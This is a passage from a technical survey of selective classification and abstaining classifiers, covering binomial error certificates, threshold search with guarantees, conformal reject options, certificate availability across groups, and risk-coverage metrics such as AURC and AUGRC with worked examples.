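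With no errors, the condition becomes (1 − *λ*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *δ*. For a 5% cap and 95% confidence, 0.95<sup>58</sup> is 0.051 and 0.95<sup>59</sup> is 0.0485, so the designer needs 59 accepted cases. For a 1% cap they need 299. Each error in the sample raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed to certify at most 5% | Cases needed to certify at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
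| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

As a rule of thumb, a designer needs about 3/*λ* error-free cases to certify a cap of *λ* with 95% confidence, so a cap one-fifth as high takes five times as many cases. Raising the confidence increases the number much less. Certifying the 5% cap with 99.9% confidence takes 135 error-free cases, a little over twice as many as with 95%.

Only accepted cases count towards these totals. If the classifier accepts 20% of inputs, someone has to label about 295 inputs to get 59 accepted ones. A good classifier can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 cases.

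### Searching for a threshold without losing the guarantee

The binomial bound applies to a single threshold that the designer fixed beforehand. Testing many thresholds and keeping the best one raises the chance of a false certificate, because each test could produce one.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by keeping the number of tests small. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), is a binary search:

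1. Sort the *m* calibration examples by confidence and try the middle score as the threshold.
2. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute the binomial upper bound on the error rate, using *δ* divided by the number of steps in the search.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes about log₂ *m* steps.

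With 25,000 calibration examples, the search takes 15 steps. For 99.9% confidence, each test then allows a failure probability of 0.001/15. This raises the number of error-free cases needed to certify an error rate of at most 2% from 342 to 476, which matters little when thousands of examples are available.

The best-known result comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. With 99.9% confidence, SGR guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while the ResNet-50 network answered 59% of the test images. The measured error rate on those images was 1.9%. When only the first guess counted, the network answered 26% of the images under the same guarantee. ResNet-50 is long out of date, so these coverage figures are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment showed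 that a designer could add a guarantee to a large neural network without retraining it.

SGR's guarantee also holds with high probability, and it applies to the bound that the algorithm returns. When the scores are poor, this bound can be far from the user's target, so users should check that it is below the target. The proof also has a gap, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on labels that the search has already used. This does little harm if the true error rate never falls as the threshold gets lower, because the search can then go wrong along only one path. If the scores rank inputs erratically, dividing *δ* by the number of steps may not be enough to guarantee the bound.

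*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by fixing the list of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and certifies the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. Because there are many tests, they must be run in a way that keeps the total chance of a false certificate below *δ*.

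The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. It always works, but it needs more data than necessary when the list is long. It is often better to test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the one most likely to be safe, usually a strict one, and moving towards lower thresholds. Each test uses the whole of *δ*, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The designer can use any threshold that passed, and normally takes the lowest.

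No correction is needed because testing stops at the first failure. The first threshold in the order whose true error rate is above the target passes its test with probability at most *δ*. If it fails, no later threshold is tested, so the procedure certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most *δ*.

This argument works for any order, even if the error rate rises and falls along the way, but a bad order can leave the designer without a usable threshold. With a 5% cap and 95% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 calibration cases cannot pass. A sequence that begins there stops immediately, even if lower thresholds would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with *δ* divided among them.

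Learn-then-Test can certify several settings and several kinds of error at once. For example, a filter with a review band has two cut-offs, and a designer can test pairs of cut-offs against separate caps on misses and false blocks. The binomial test only handles outcomes scored as right or wrong, so for other losses Angelopoulos and colleagues use a test that works for any loss between 0 and 1.

The guarantee is that, with high probability over the choice of calibration set, the average loss over future cases stays below the target. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as this average, so low losses on some inputs can offset high losses on others.

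### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed in the late 1990s, outputs a set of classes instead of a single class. For each class, the method measures how unusual the input would be if it belonged to that class, compared with examples whose class is known. It keeps the class unless the input would be among the most unusual fraction *ε*. The set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

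In the usual version, which uses a single calibration set, this guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. For example, suppose a designer uses 99 calibration examples and *ε* = 5%, and no scores are tied. Averaged over the possible calibration sets, 5% of the prediction sets miss the true class. But the designer has only one calibration set, and about 44% of the possible ones lead to a miss rate above 5%.

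With two classes, a prediction set can contain one class, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a classifier with a reject option by accepting only sets with one class. A set with both classes leads to an ambiguity rejection, and an empty set leads to a novelty rejection because neither class fits the input well.

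A conformal error rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Empty sets are always wrong, since they leave out the true class, and sets with both classes are never wrong. The remaining errors all fall on the accepted predictions, whose error rate is

(*ε* − share of empty sets) ÷ (share of sets with one class).

Suppose a system processes 1,000 inputs with *ε* = 5% and gives 10 empty sets, 600 sets with one class and 390 with both. It makes about 50 errors in total. All 10 empty sets are errors, so about 40 of the 600 accepted predictions are wrong, or 6.7%. If only 200 sets had contained one class, with the same number of empty sets, the error rate among accepted predictions would have been 20%.

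This calculation uses no labels beyond the calibration set, so a designer can plot estimated error against rejections for many values of *ε* before anyone checks the new cases. The estimate becomes noisy when the system accepts few predictions. Some rejection rates may also be impossible to achieve. In Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' experiment on whether chemicals biodegrade, no value of *ε* produced a single class for more than about 40% of inputs, so the classifier always rejected at least about 60%.

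The formula is exact when the system receives each true class before making the next prediction, which is rarely practical. For one fixed calibration set of *h* examples, a high-probability version lowers *ε* by √(ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*h*). With 500 examples and 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05), the reduction is 5.5 percentage points, so a designer who wants at most 10% of all prediction sets to be wrong must set *ε* to 4.5%.

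Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues put this lowered value into their formula to bound the error rate among accepted predictions. If 1% of sets are empty and 60% contain one class, the formula gives a bound of 5.9%. However, their derivation is valid only for the original 10%, which gives a bound of 15%. A direct binomial test usually gives a tighter bound. If a designer labels 300 accepted cases separately and finds 18 errors, they can certify an error rate of about 9% with the same confidence. Conformal prediction is useful for distinguishing the two kinds of rejection, but a direct test is the better choice for guaranteeing an error rate among accepted predictions.

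### When there is too little data for a certificate

A valid procedure can protect against false certificates by almost never issuing any certificate at all. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies availability, the probability that a calibration set of a given size will produce a certificate.

Suppose an operator wants separate certificates for *J* groups of cases, because a classifier that is safe on average can be unsafe for one tool or one group of patients. To keep the total chance of a false certificate below *δ*, each group gets *δ*/*J*. Let *k*<sub>max</sub> be the largest number of errors that still passes the binomial test:

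*k*<sub>max</sub> = largest *k* for which P(Bin(*n*, *λ*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *δ*/*J*.

If the true error rate in the group is *r*, then

availability = P(Bin(*n*, *r*) ≤ *k*<sub>max</sub>).

The first line uses the cap to calculate how many errors the designer can allow. The second uses the true error rate to calculate how often the classifier will stay within that limit. A designer with a rough estimate of *r* can therefore plan how many labels to collect. Priye and colleagues checked the formula in 432 simulated settings, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.07 percentage points.

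For example, if the cap is 10%, the true error rate is 5% and *δ* is 5%, one group needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of a certificate. The group passes if it has at most 11 errors, which happens just over 80% of the time at that error rate.

The number of accepted examples each group needs rises slowly with the number of groups, from 287 for five groups to 450 for fifty and 600 for five hundred. The total grows quickly because every group needs its own examples. Fifty groups need 22,500 in total, about 126 times as many as one group.

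The gap between the true error rate and the cap matters far more. If the true error rate in the fifty groups is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 examples instead of 450. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so shrinking the gap from five points to one multiplies that number by about 25. The rest of the increase comes from the greater variability of errors at the higher rate. An operator would usually do better to raise the threshold and accept fewer cases than to collect 670,000 labels across the fifty groups.

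Priye and colleagues measured certified coverage in four applications, this time with a *δ* of 10%. Within each group, they used the fixed-order test from Learn-then-Test, starting from a threshold chosen on separate data. Each cell below shows coverage with one certificate for all cases, followed by coverage with a certificate for every group.

| Application | Groups | Correct without abstaining | Error at most 30% | Error at most 20% | Error at most 10% |
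|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by an AI agent | 4 | 83% | 100% / 84% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 | 89% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 | 86% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 | 76% | 100% / 86% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

The agent that makes tool calls is wrong 17% of the time when it never abstains, so it already satisfies a 20% cap on errors. But its average certified coverage was only 79%, because the three-point gap between its error rate and the cap is hard to establish with a pool of 753 records.

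Splitting the cases into groups, each with its own threshold, can raise or lower coverage. With a 20% cap, certified coverage for film recommendations rose from 65% to 79% with two groups. It stayed high with a few more groups, then fell as each group had too few examples.

The applications are not directly comparable. The comment filter had a pool of 8,000 cases, more than ten times as many as the agent, and its coverage was measured only on comments it had already labelled toxic. Its task was also easier, since blocking a toxic comment counted as correct even if the filter predicted the wrong kind of toxicity. Each application used a single trained model, so a different model could give quite different figures.

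When a designer can merge groups, the choice of grouping affects how many cases can be certified. In simulations with known error rates, the best groupings that Priye and colleagues' planner found increased average coverage by 15.7 percentage points over a simple method that balanced the number of examples. When the planner estimated the error rates from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points because it selected groupings that looked good by chance. Choosing among candidate groupings on separate data raised the gain to 6.0 points. Most of that gain came from a minority of settings, and the median gain was close to zero.

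Dividing *δ* unevenly looks more promising than searching for clever groupings. Certificates stay valid as long as the designer fixes the shares in advance and they add up to no more than *δ*, so the designer can give larger shares to groups that are close to passing. This added an average of 3.8 points of coverage when the error rates were known and 1.1 when they were estimated.

Merging groups also changes what a certificate means. In a test on requests to a conversational assistant, allowing merges only within the same scenario reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. Even the planner that reached the most scenarios certified any requests in only about 5.5 of the 18 scenarios on average. An operator looking only at total coverage would not notice that the system declines every request in most scenarios.

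### How much coverage a guarantee costs

Rafe and Das compared ordinary thresholds with guaranteed ones on the same decisions. The models sorted requests and made workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, they used Learn-then-Test on 50 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows coverage, with the measured error rate in brackets.

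| Model and task | Ordinary threshold | Guaranteed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, requests | 93% (4.9%) | 52.8% (0.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B, requests | 95% (5.3%) | 50.7% (1.6%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, requests | 85% (4.9%) | 25.3% (3.9%) |
| Kev-9B, requests | 61% (4.9%) | 0% |
| Jev, workflow decisions | 17% (5.8%) | 8.3% (2.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, workflow decisions | 41% (4.9%) | 16.3% (0.6%) |

The guarantee reduced coverage on requests by more than 40 percentage points for Jev, the probability model used in the guardrail described earlier. Other models lost all their coverage. On workflow decisions, only three of the 16 set-ups had any guaranteed coverage.

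Some of this loss is unavoidable. At the ordinary threshold, Jev's measured error rate was 4.9%, and the upper bound on its true rate was 6.6%. The measured rate is so close to the cap that no valid test is likely to certify that threshold from a few hundred examples.

The rest depends on the testing procedure. With 50 thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, each test allows a failure probability of 0.2%, so a threshold needs at least 122 accepted cases to pass, even with no errors. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would lower that minimum to 45. Jev made only about three errors in the 317 requests it accepted under the guarantee, which suggests that a more efficient test or a larger calibration set could have certified a lower threshold. The drop from 93% to 52.8% therefore results from using this guarantee with this amount of data, and a designer can reduce it.

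The choice of candidate thresholds also matters. Gemma-4-31B had no guaranteed coverage when Rafe and Das used the probabilities it assigned to each option instead of the ones it wrote in its reply. Its top option had a probability of at least 0.999 for 96% of requests, so a list of thresholds fixed beforehand could not separate its more doubtful answers from the rest. Using separate data to space the candidates by rank could avoid this.

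Rafe and Das also tested requests that matched none of the 150 types, which the 5% target did not cover. With an ordinary threshold, Jev accepted 31% of these requests and sent them to the wrong place. Adding "out of scope" to the list of options reduced this to 19.5%, and Jev still accepted about 92% of the requests it was meant to handle.

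## What does sweeping the threshold show?

A designer sweeps the threshold by trying every value that would change a decision on a set of labelled cases and recording coverage and selective risk at each one. The resulting curve shows how many extra errors come with each gain in coverage. Designers also use it to compare two scores before choosing a threshold.

The sweep takes one pass through the data:

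1. Run the classifier on *n* labelled cases, and note each confidence score and whether the prediction was right.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Start with the threshold above the highest score, where the classifier accepts nothing.
4. Lower the threshold to the next score, accept that case, and add one to the error count if the prediction was wrong.
5. Record coverage and selective risk. Repeat from step 4 until the classifier accepts every case.

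Cases with equal scores have to go in together, because no threshold can separate them.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. The last column below gives the selective risk for a score that ranks all four errors last.

| Cases accepted | Newest prediction | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all cases | Selective risk, best ordering |
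|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 8 | right | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Selective risk can rise and fall as coverage increases, because each error raises it and each correct prediction after an error lowers it. With a 20% cap on selective risk, 40% coverage fails but 60% passes, so a search that stopped at the first failure would select 30%. In a sample this small, these fluctuations mean little. But if selective risk clearly rises as coverage falls in a large sample, the classifier's most confident predictions are wrong more often than its less confident ones.

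El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this exchange the risk-coverage trade-off and asked how good a curve any learning method could achieve. They studied noise-free problems, where at least one classifier on the designer's list is always right. The trade-off runs from an ordinary classifier, which answers everything, to one that must never be wrong and should answer as much as it can.

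They proved that the best strategy for never being wrong is to keep every classifier that fits the training data and answer only when all of them agree. The right classifier is among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be correct. If there are finitely many candidate classifiers, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If there are infinitely many, there may be no such guarantee; with linear classifiers, for example, some distributions of inputs force the strategy to reject everything. This strategy doesn't threshold a confidence score. A swept curve therefore shows only the operating points available from one score, and a different way of choosing what to reject may do better.

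### What each curve divides by

Three plots come from the same kind of sweep, and they differ in what they divide by.

| Curve | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Changes with the share of harmful cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-coverage | Accepted errors ÷ accepted cases | Accepted cases ÷ all cases | Yes |
| Error-reject | Accepted errors ÷ all cases | Rejected cases ÷ all cases | Yes |
| ROC | Harmful cases blocked ÷ all harmful cases | Harmless cases blocked ÷ all harmless cases | No |

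Chow's rule operates at the point on the error-reject curve where the slope is −*t*. The ROC curve suits a filter that either blocks or passes each case. To draw it, the designer sorts cases by risk score and blocks them one at a time, starting with the highest. The curve plots one minus the miss rate against the false-block rate, so each harmful case blocked moves it up a step and each harmless one moves it a step to the right.

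Both ROC axes divide by the size of a single class, so making harmful cases rarer leaves the curve where it was. Take a filter that blocks 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and give it 10,000 prompts:

| Harmful prompts | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | Share of passed prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 9.5% |
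| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.1% |

The filter has the same ROC point in both rows, but in the second row most of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. A designer who tests on a balanced set can therefore carry over the two rates to real use, but not the shares in the last two columns. Even the rates carry over only if the harmful and harmless prompts in use each resemble their counterparts in the test.

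The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gogulapati's test of confidence measures used the same area, with wrong predictions in place of harmful cases. The ten predictions above form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right one has the higher confidence in 20 of the 24, so the area is 0.83. The area measures only how well the scores order the predictions, so a classifier that is wrong 4% of the time could have the same area as this one, which is wrong 40% of the time.

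### Reading a safety-utility frontier

Suppose a designer has tested five settings of a filter, some of them with different models behind them:

| Setting | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 3% |
| C | 22% | 5% |
| D | 15% | 8% |
| E | 8% | 11% |

Setting B is better than C however one weighs the two kinds of mistake, because it misses fewer harmful prompts and blocks fewer harmless ones. The other four settings are on the frontier, and choosing among them requires a view on how bad each kind of mistake is.

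If the operator can choose randomly between two settings, as on the error-reject curve, D is also no longer worth using. Using B for a random half of the prompts and E for the rest gives an average miss rate of 14% and a false-block rate of 7%, both lower than D's. El-Yaniv and Wiener include this option in their definition of a selective classifier, where the selection function gives each input a probability of acceptance. A safety filter should make the same random choice every time for a given prompt, so that a user can't resubmit a blocked prompt until it gets through.

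Mixing two thresholds gives a straight line between their points on the ROC and error-reject plots, because the denominators there stay fixed, but not on the risk-coverage plot. In the ten-case example, one threshold accepts three cases with no errors and another accepts eight with two errors. Using each threshold half the time accepts 5.5 cases and makes one error on average, for a selective risk of 18%. A straight line between the two points would give 12.5% at its midpoint.

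A frontier drawn in rates can also make a move look better than it is, because it leaves out the share of prompts that are harmful. Going from B to E lowers the miss rate by 12 points and raises the false-block rate by 8. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the move catches 12 more harmful prompts and blocks 792 more harmless ones, or 66 for each additional harmful prompt caught. If half are harmful, it catches 600 more and wrongly blocks 400 more. An operator should convert the rates into counts at the expected share of harmful prompts before choosing a point.

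### Summarising a curve in one number

To rank many scores, researchers reduce each risk-coverage curve to one number, most commonly the area under the curve (AURC). *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines AURC as the average selective risk over all thresholds in the sweep, so lower is better. For the ten predictions, the selective risks add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the target coverage at random.

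A classifier that makes many mistakes has a high AURC even if its confidence scores are excellent. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of the best possible ordering, which puts every error below every correct prediction. In the example, the best ordering has selective risk only from the seventh case onwards, and its AURC is

(1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10) ÷ 10 = 0.113.

The difference, 0.076, is the excess AURC. For a large test set with overall error rate *r*, the lowest possible AURC is close to *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). Geifman and colleagues gave the example of a network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Its selective risk was about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage. The best ordering would have had no errors up to 71% coverage and an AURC of 0.048.

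Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's overall error rate *r*, although it was meant to isolate the quality of the ordering. If the scores are random, selective risk is about *r* at every coverage, so excess AURC is about −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). This is 0.31 for a classifier with 40% errors and 0.05 for one with 5% errors, although both orderings are worthless. Comparing excess AURC between classifiers of different accuracy can therefore mislead.

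Some researchers compute the AURC differently, joining the points with straight lines and leaving out coverage below 1/*n*, which would give 0.187 instead of 0.189 in the ten-case example. A more serious problem is that the usual estimates of AURC are biased when the test set is small, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) shows.

### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

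An error counts towards selective risk at every threshold that accepts it, and it raises that risk most when few other cases are accepted. In a list of ten cases, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to AURC, while moving one from tenth place to ninth adds 0.011. In general, moving an error up from place *t* + 1 to place *t* in a list of *n* cases adds 1/(*tn*).

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, objected that this can reverse the ranking of two systems. Three invented sets of ten predictions illustrate the problem:

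| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC of the confidence score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| Y | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| Z | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

X and Y are equally accurate and put equally many pairs in the right order, but Y has half the AURC of X. Z is less accurate than X and orders its predictions worse, but it also has a lower AURC than X.

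Traub and colleagues proposed replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which is accepted errors divided by all cases. This is the vertical axis of the error-reject curve. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all coverages. Moving an error up one place now adds the same amount, 1/*n*², wherever it is in the list. Write *a* for accuracy and *A* for the AUROC of the confidence score. Then

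AUGRC = (1 − *A*) *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

For the ten original predictions this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The second term is what would remain with the best ordering. Each term falls or stays the same when the ordering improves, and the total falls when accuracy improves, so Z can no longer beat X. AUGRC also equals half the chance that, of two randomly drawn cases, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues' text leaves out the "half", but their formula includes it.)

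The choice of measure changed results on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them. In one comparison on small colour photographs, AURC was lower (better) for the system with lower accuracy and worse ordering. This happened because the other system made a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors produced the peaks in its selective risk up to about 27% coverage. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC partly penalised the system for flaws in the test set.

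This is a good reason to use AUGRC for benchmarks, but confident errors still matter. An operator who will accept only the most confident fifth of predictions cares mainly about errors in that fifth, and should look at that part of the curve instead of either area.

### Comparing two systems at the same coverage

The area under a curve averages over coverages that an operator may never use, and two curves with the same area can cross. At 40% coverage, system X in the table above has a selective risk of 25% and system Y has a risk of 0%. At 90% coverage, X has a risk of 11% and Y has a risk of 22%. Y is better for an operator who can review 60% of cases by hand, and X is better for one who can review only 10%.

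The designer should compare the systems' selective risks at the same coverage, or their coverages at the same selective risk. Comparing them at the same threshold would not help, because a threshold of 0.8 can accept half the cases in one system and nearly all in another. Comparing one system's 2% selective risk with another's 4% is also unfair if the first answers half as many cases.

At low coverage these comparisons become unreliable. When the classifier accepts *k* cases, one error changes selective risk by 1/*k*, so the left end of the curve depends on very few predictions. Albzour and Lam (2026) provide an example in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They trained two small neural networks to label cervical screening images of single cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities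 of both. They used 917 images in five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every image has been tested.

| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 917 images | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| AURC, average of the five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, all predictions pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |

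The two systems differ little in accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The last row shows a much larger gap, but the single network's figure there depends on one image. The ensemble got its 668 most confident predictions right, while the single network got only its first 168 right before it accepted an image it had misclassified. That error raised its selective risk from zero to just 1 in 169, or 0.6%, which many operators would tolerate. By the formula for AURC, the same error also adds about 0.0018 to the pooled area, which is a quarter of the single network's total and nearly as much as the ensemble's entire area.

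Pooling may have made the single network look worse. Albzour and Lam rescaled the scores separately in each fold, so a confidence of 0.95 may mean different things in different folds, and pooling mixes these scores in a single list. The fold averages avoid this problem, and the ensemble still does better on them, with a lower AURC in all five folds. This is better evidence than the 72.8%, but the folds share training images, and Albzour and Lam advise caution about a test based on five folds.

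The ensemble also missed four more abnormal cells than the single network, while raising ten fewer false alarms. AURC counts both kinds of error equally. At full coverage, the single network is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as most people running a screening programme would. A curve that weights each error by how harmful it is would account for this, but Albzour and Lam did not plot one. The selective risks would also differ in practice, because almost three quarters of their images were of abnormal cells, whereas most cells in a real screening population are normal.

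### Why real curves fall short of the best ordering

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the distance between a real curve and the best one. For a classifier with overall accuracy *a*, the best ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage *a* and of *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The selective-classification gap at coverage *c* is this accuracy minus the classifier's own accuracy at that coverage. In the ten-case example, the gap is 20 percentage points at half coverage and zero at 80%. The average gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

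A score usually cannot close the gap completely, because the best ordering depends on knowing which predictions turned out wrong. In the earlier case, where error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, ranking predictions by their exact error probabilities gives a selective risk of 12.5% at half coverage, while the best ordering has no errors until 75% coverage. The AURC is 0.125, compared with 0.034 for the best ordering, an excess of 0.091. No score based on the same information could do better, so excess AURC overstates how much a designer could gain from improving the score.

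Rabanser and Papernot put an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + other.

- Noise is the error that even a perfect classifier would make on the accepted inputs, because the classes overlap.
- Approximation is the extra error from a model that is too simple to learn the right answer.
- Ranking is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs, compared with accepting those where the classifier is most likely to be right.
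- Sampling is the random variation from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of its size.
- The last term covers incomplete training and changes between the training data and the data in use.

The bound is better for listing the causes of the gap than for measuring how much each contributes. With approximation measured as described here, the first two terms already add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so adding the ranking term counts some errors twice. Rabanser and Papernot's formula for approximation is also faulty because, with two classes, it gives zero whenever the classifier predicts the positive class, even if the negative class is the better prediction. They acknowledge that the terms interact and that a designer cannot always tell which one is responsible.

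Their experiments are more informative because they change one cause at a time. Larger networks had curves closer to the best ordering than a small network did, both on photographs of everyday objects and on photographs of cars. The gap from the best ordering was wider on images whose labels people disagreed about. It also widened as they corrupted test images more severely, and when the test images of tissue came from a different hospital.

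Rabanser and Papernot repeated some of this with Gemma 3, a family of language models, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 59.6% for the model with 4 billion parameters and 74.5% for the one with 12 billion, and excess AURC fell from 0.107 to 0.082. They conclude that more capacity narrows the gap to the best ordering, and it did here because the larger model made fewer mistakes. But the larger model doesn't seem to have ordered its answers any better. Random scores would have given an excess of about 0.31 at the smaller model's accuracy and 0.22 at the larger model's. The smaller model's actual excess was 35% of its random value, and the larger model's was 37%. On the second test, of science questions, both were at about 35%.

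The 4-billion-parameter model had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Random confidence scores would give an excess AURC of at most about 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence ranked its answers little better than chance. However, Rabanser and Papernot chose the quarters by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so some of the "noisy" questions may have clear answers but be hard for models.

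To improve the ordering itself, a designer needs a score that contains new information. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs, ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most. They also check whether the ordering can still be improved by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On an easy set of photographs with ten classes, the second model learned little beyond what the classifier's confidence already contained. On harder sets with 100 or more classes, it learned a good deal more, except when the classifier was an ensemble.

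Training can worsen how a network orders its most confident predictions. Geifman and colleagues followed a network through training and measured excess AURC separately for its 5,000 most confident and 5,000 least confident predictions. The ordering of the least confident predictions improved until training ended, but the ordering of the most confident was best around the 130th pass through the data and then deteriorated, and by the end of training it was among the worst. They got better orderings by taking each input's confidence from a suitable earlier version of the network. The deterioration matters most to operators who work at low coverage, because they accept only the most confident predictions.

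### Rescaling the scores

Designers often calibrate a classifier after training so that its scores match observed frequencies. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but any rescaling that keeps their order changes only the threshold at each point on the curve, not the curve itself. For example, if a designer squares every score, a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.64.

The first exception is tied scores. Histogram binning, a common calibration method, creates ties by giving every score in a range the same value. If it put the ten predictions into two groups of five, a threshold could accept either five cases, with a selective risk of 20%, or all ten, with a selective risk of 40%. The error-free point at 30% coverage would be lost. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) gives this loss of detail as the reason binning can improve calibration without improving selective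 classification.

Temperature scaling, probably the most widely used method, is a less obvious exception. A neural network computes a number *z* for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by a constant *T*. The most likely class stays the same, and its probability becomes

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp((*z*<sub>*j*</sub> − *z*<sub>max</sub>)/*T*)),

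where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes the sum has one term, so confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and changing *T* cannot reorder the inputs. With three or more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three:

| | Probabilities at *T* = 1 | Probabilities at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |
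| Second input | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.16 |

The first input has the higher confidence at *T* = 1 and the second at *T* = 3. At low temperatures, confidence depends almost entirely on how close the second-highest class score is to the highest, and the two are close for the second input. At high temperatures, all the class scores matter, and the first input has two other classes with moderately high scores. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four classes, in which the confidence ranking of three images is different at each of three temperatures.

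It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that only a tiny share of inputs can change places in the ranking, because the confidences of any two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. But two inputs swap whenever one of those temperatures lies between the old setting and the new one, which need not be rare. Their experiments support their conclusion better, because temperature scaling improved calibration and left the gap largely unchanged. They also cite earlier work in which it improved the ordering slightly. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), however, found that changing the scale of the logits could noticeably move the risk-coverage curve while accuracy stayed the same. It warns that researchers could make a score look better or worse by choosing the scale. Anyone comparing scores from classifiers with many classes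 should therefore report the temperature and choose it by the same procedure for each.

The cell-image study has only two classes, so temperature scaling could not reorder the single network's predictions within a fold, and the network's AUROC stayed at 0.9907. For the ensemble, however, Albzour and Lam rescaled each network before averaging, which changed some predictions and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.3%.

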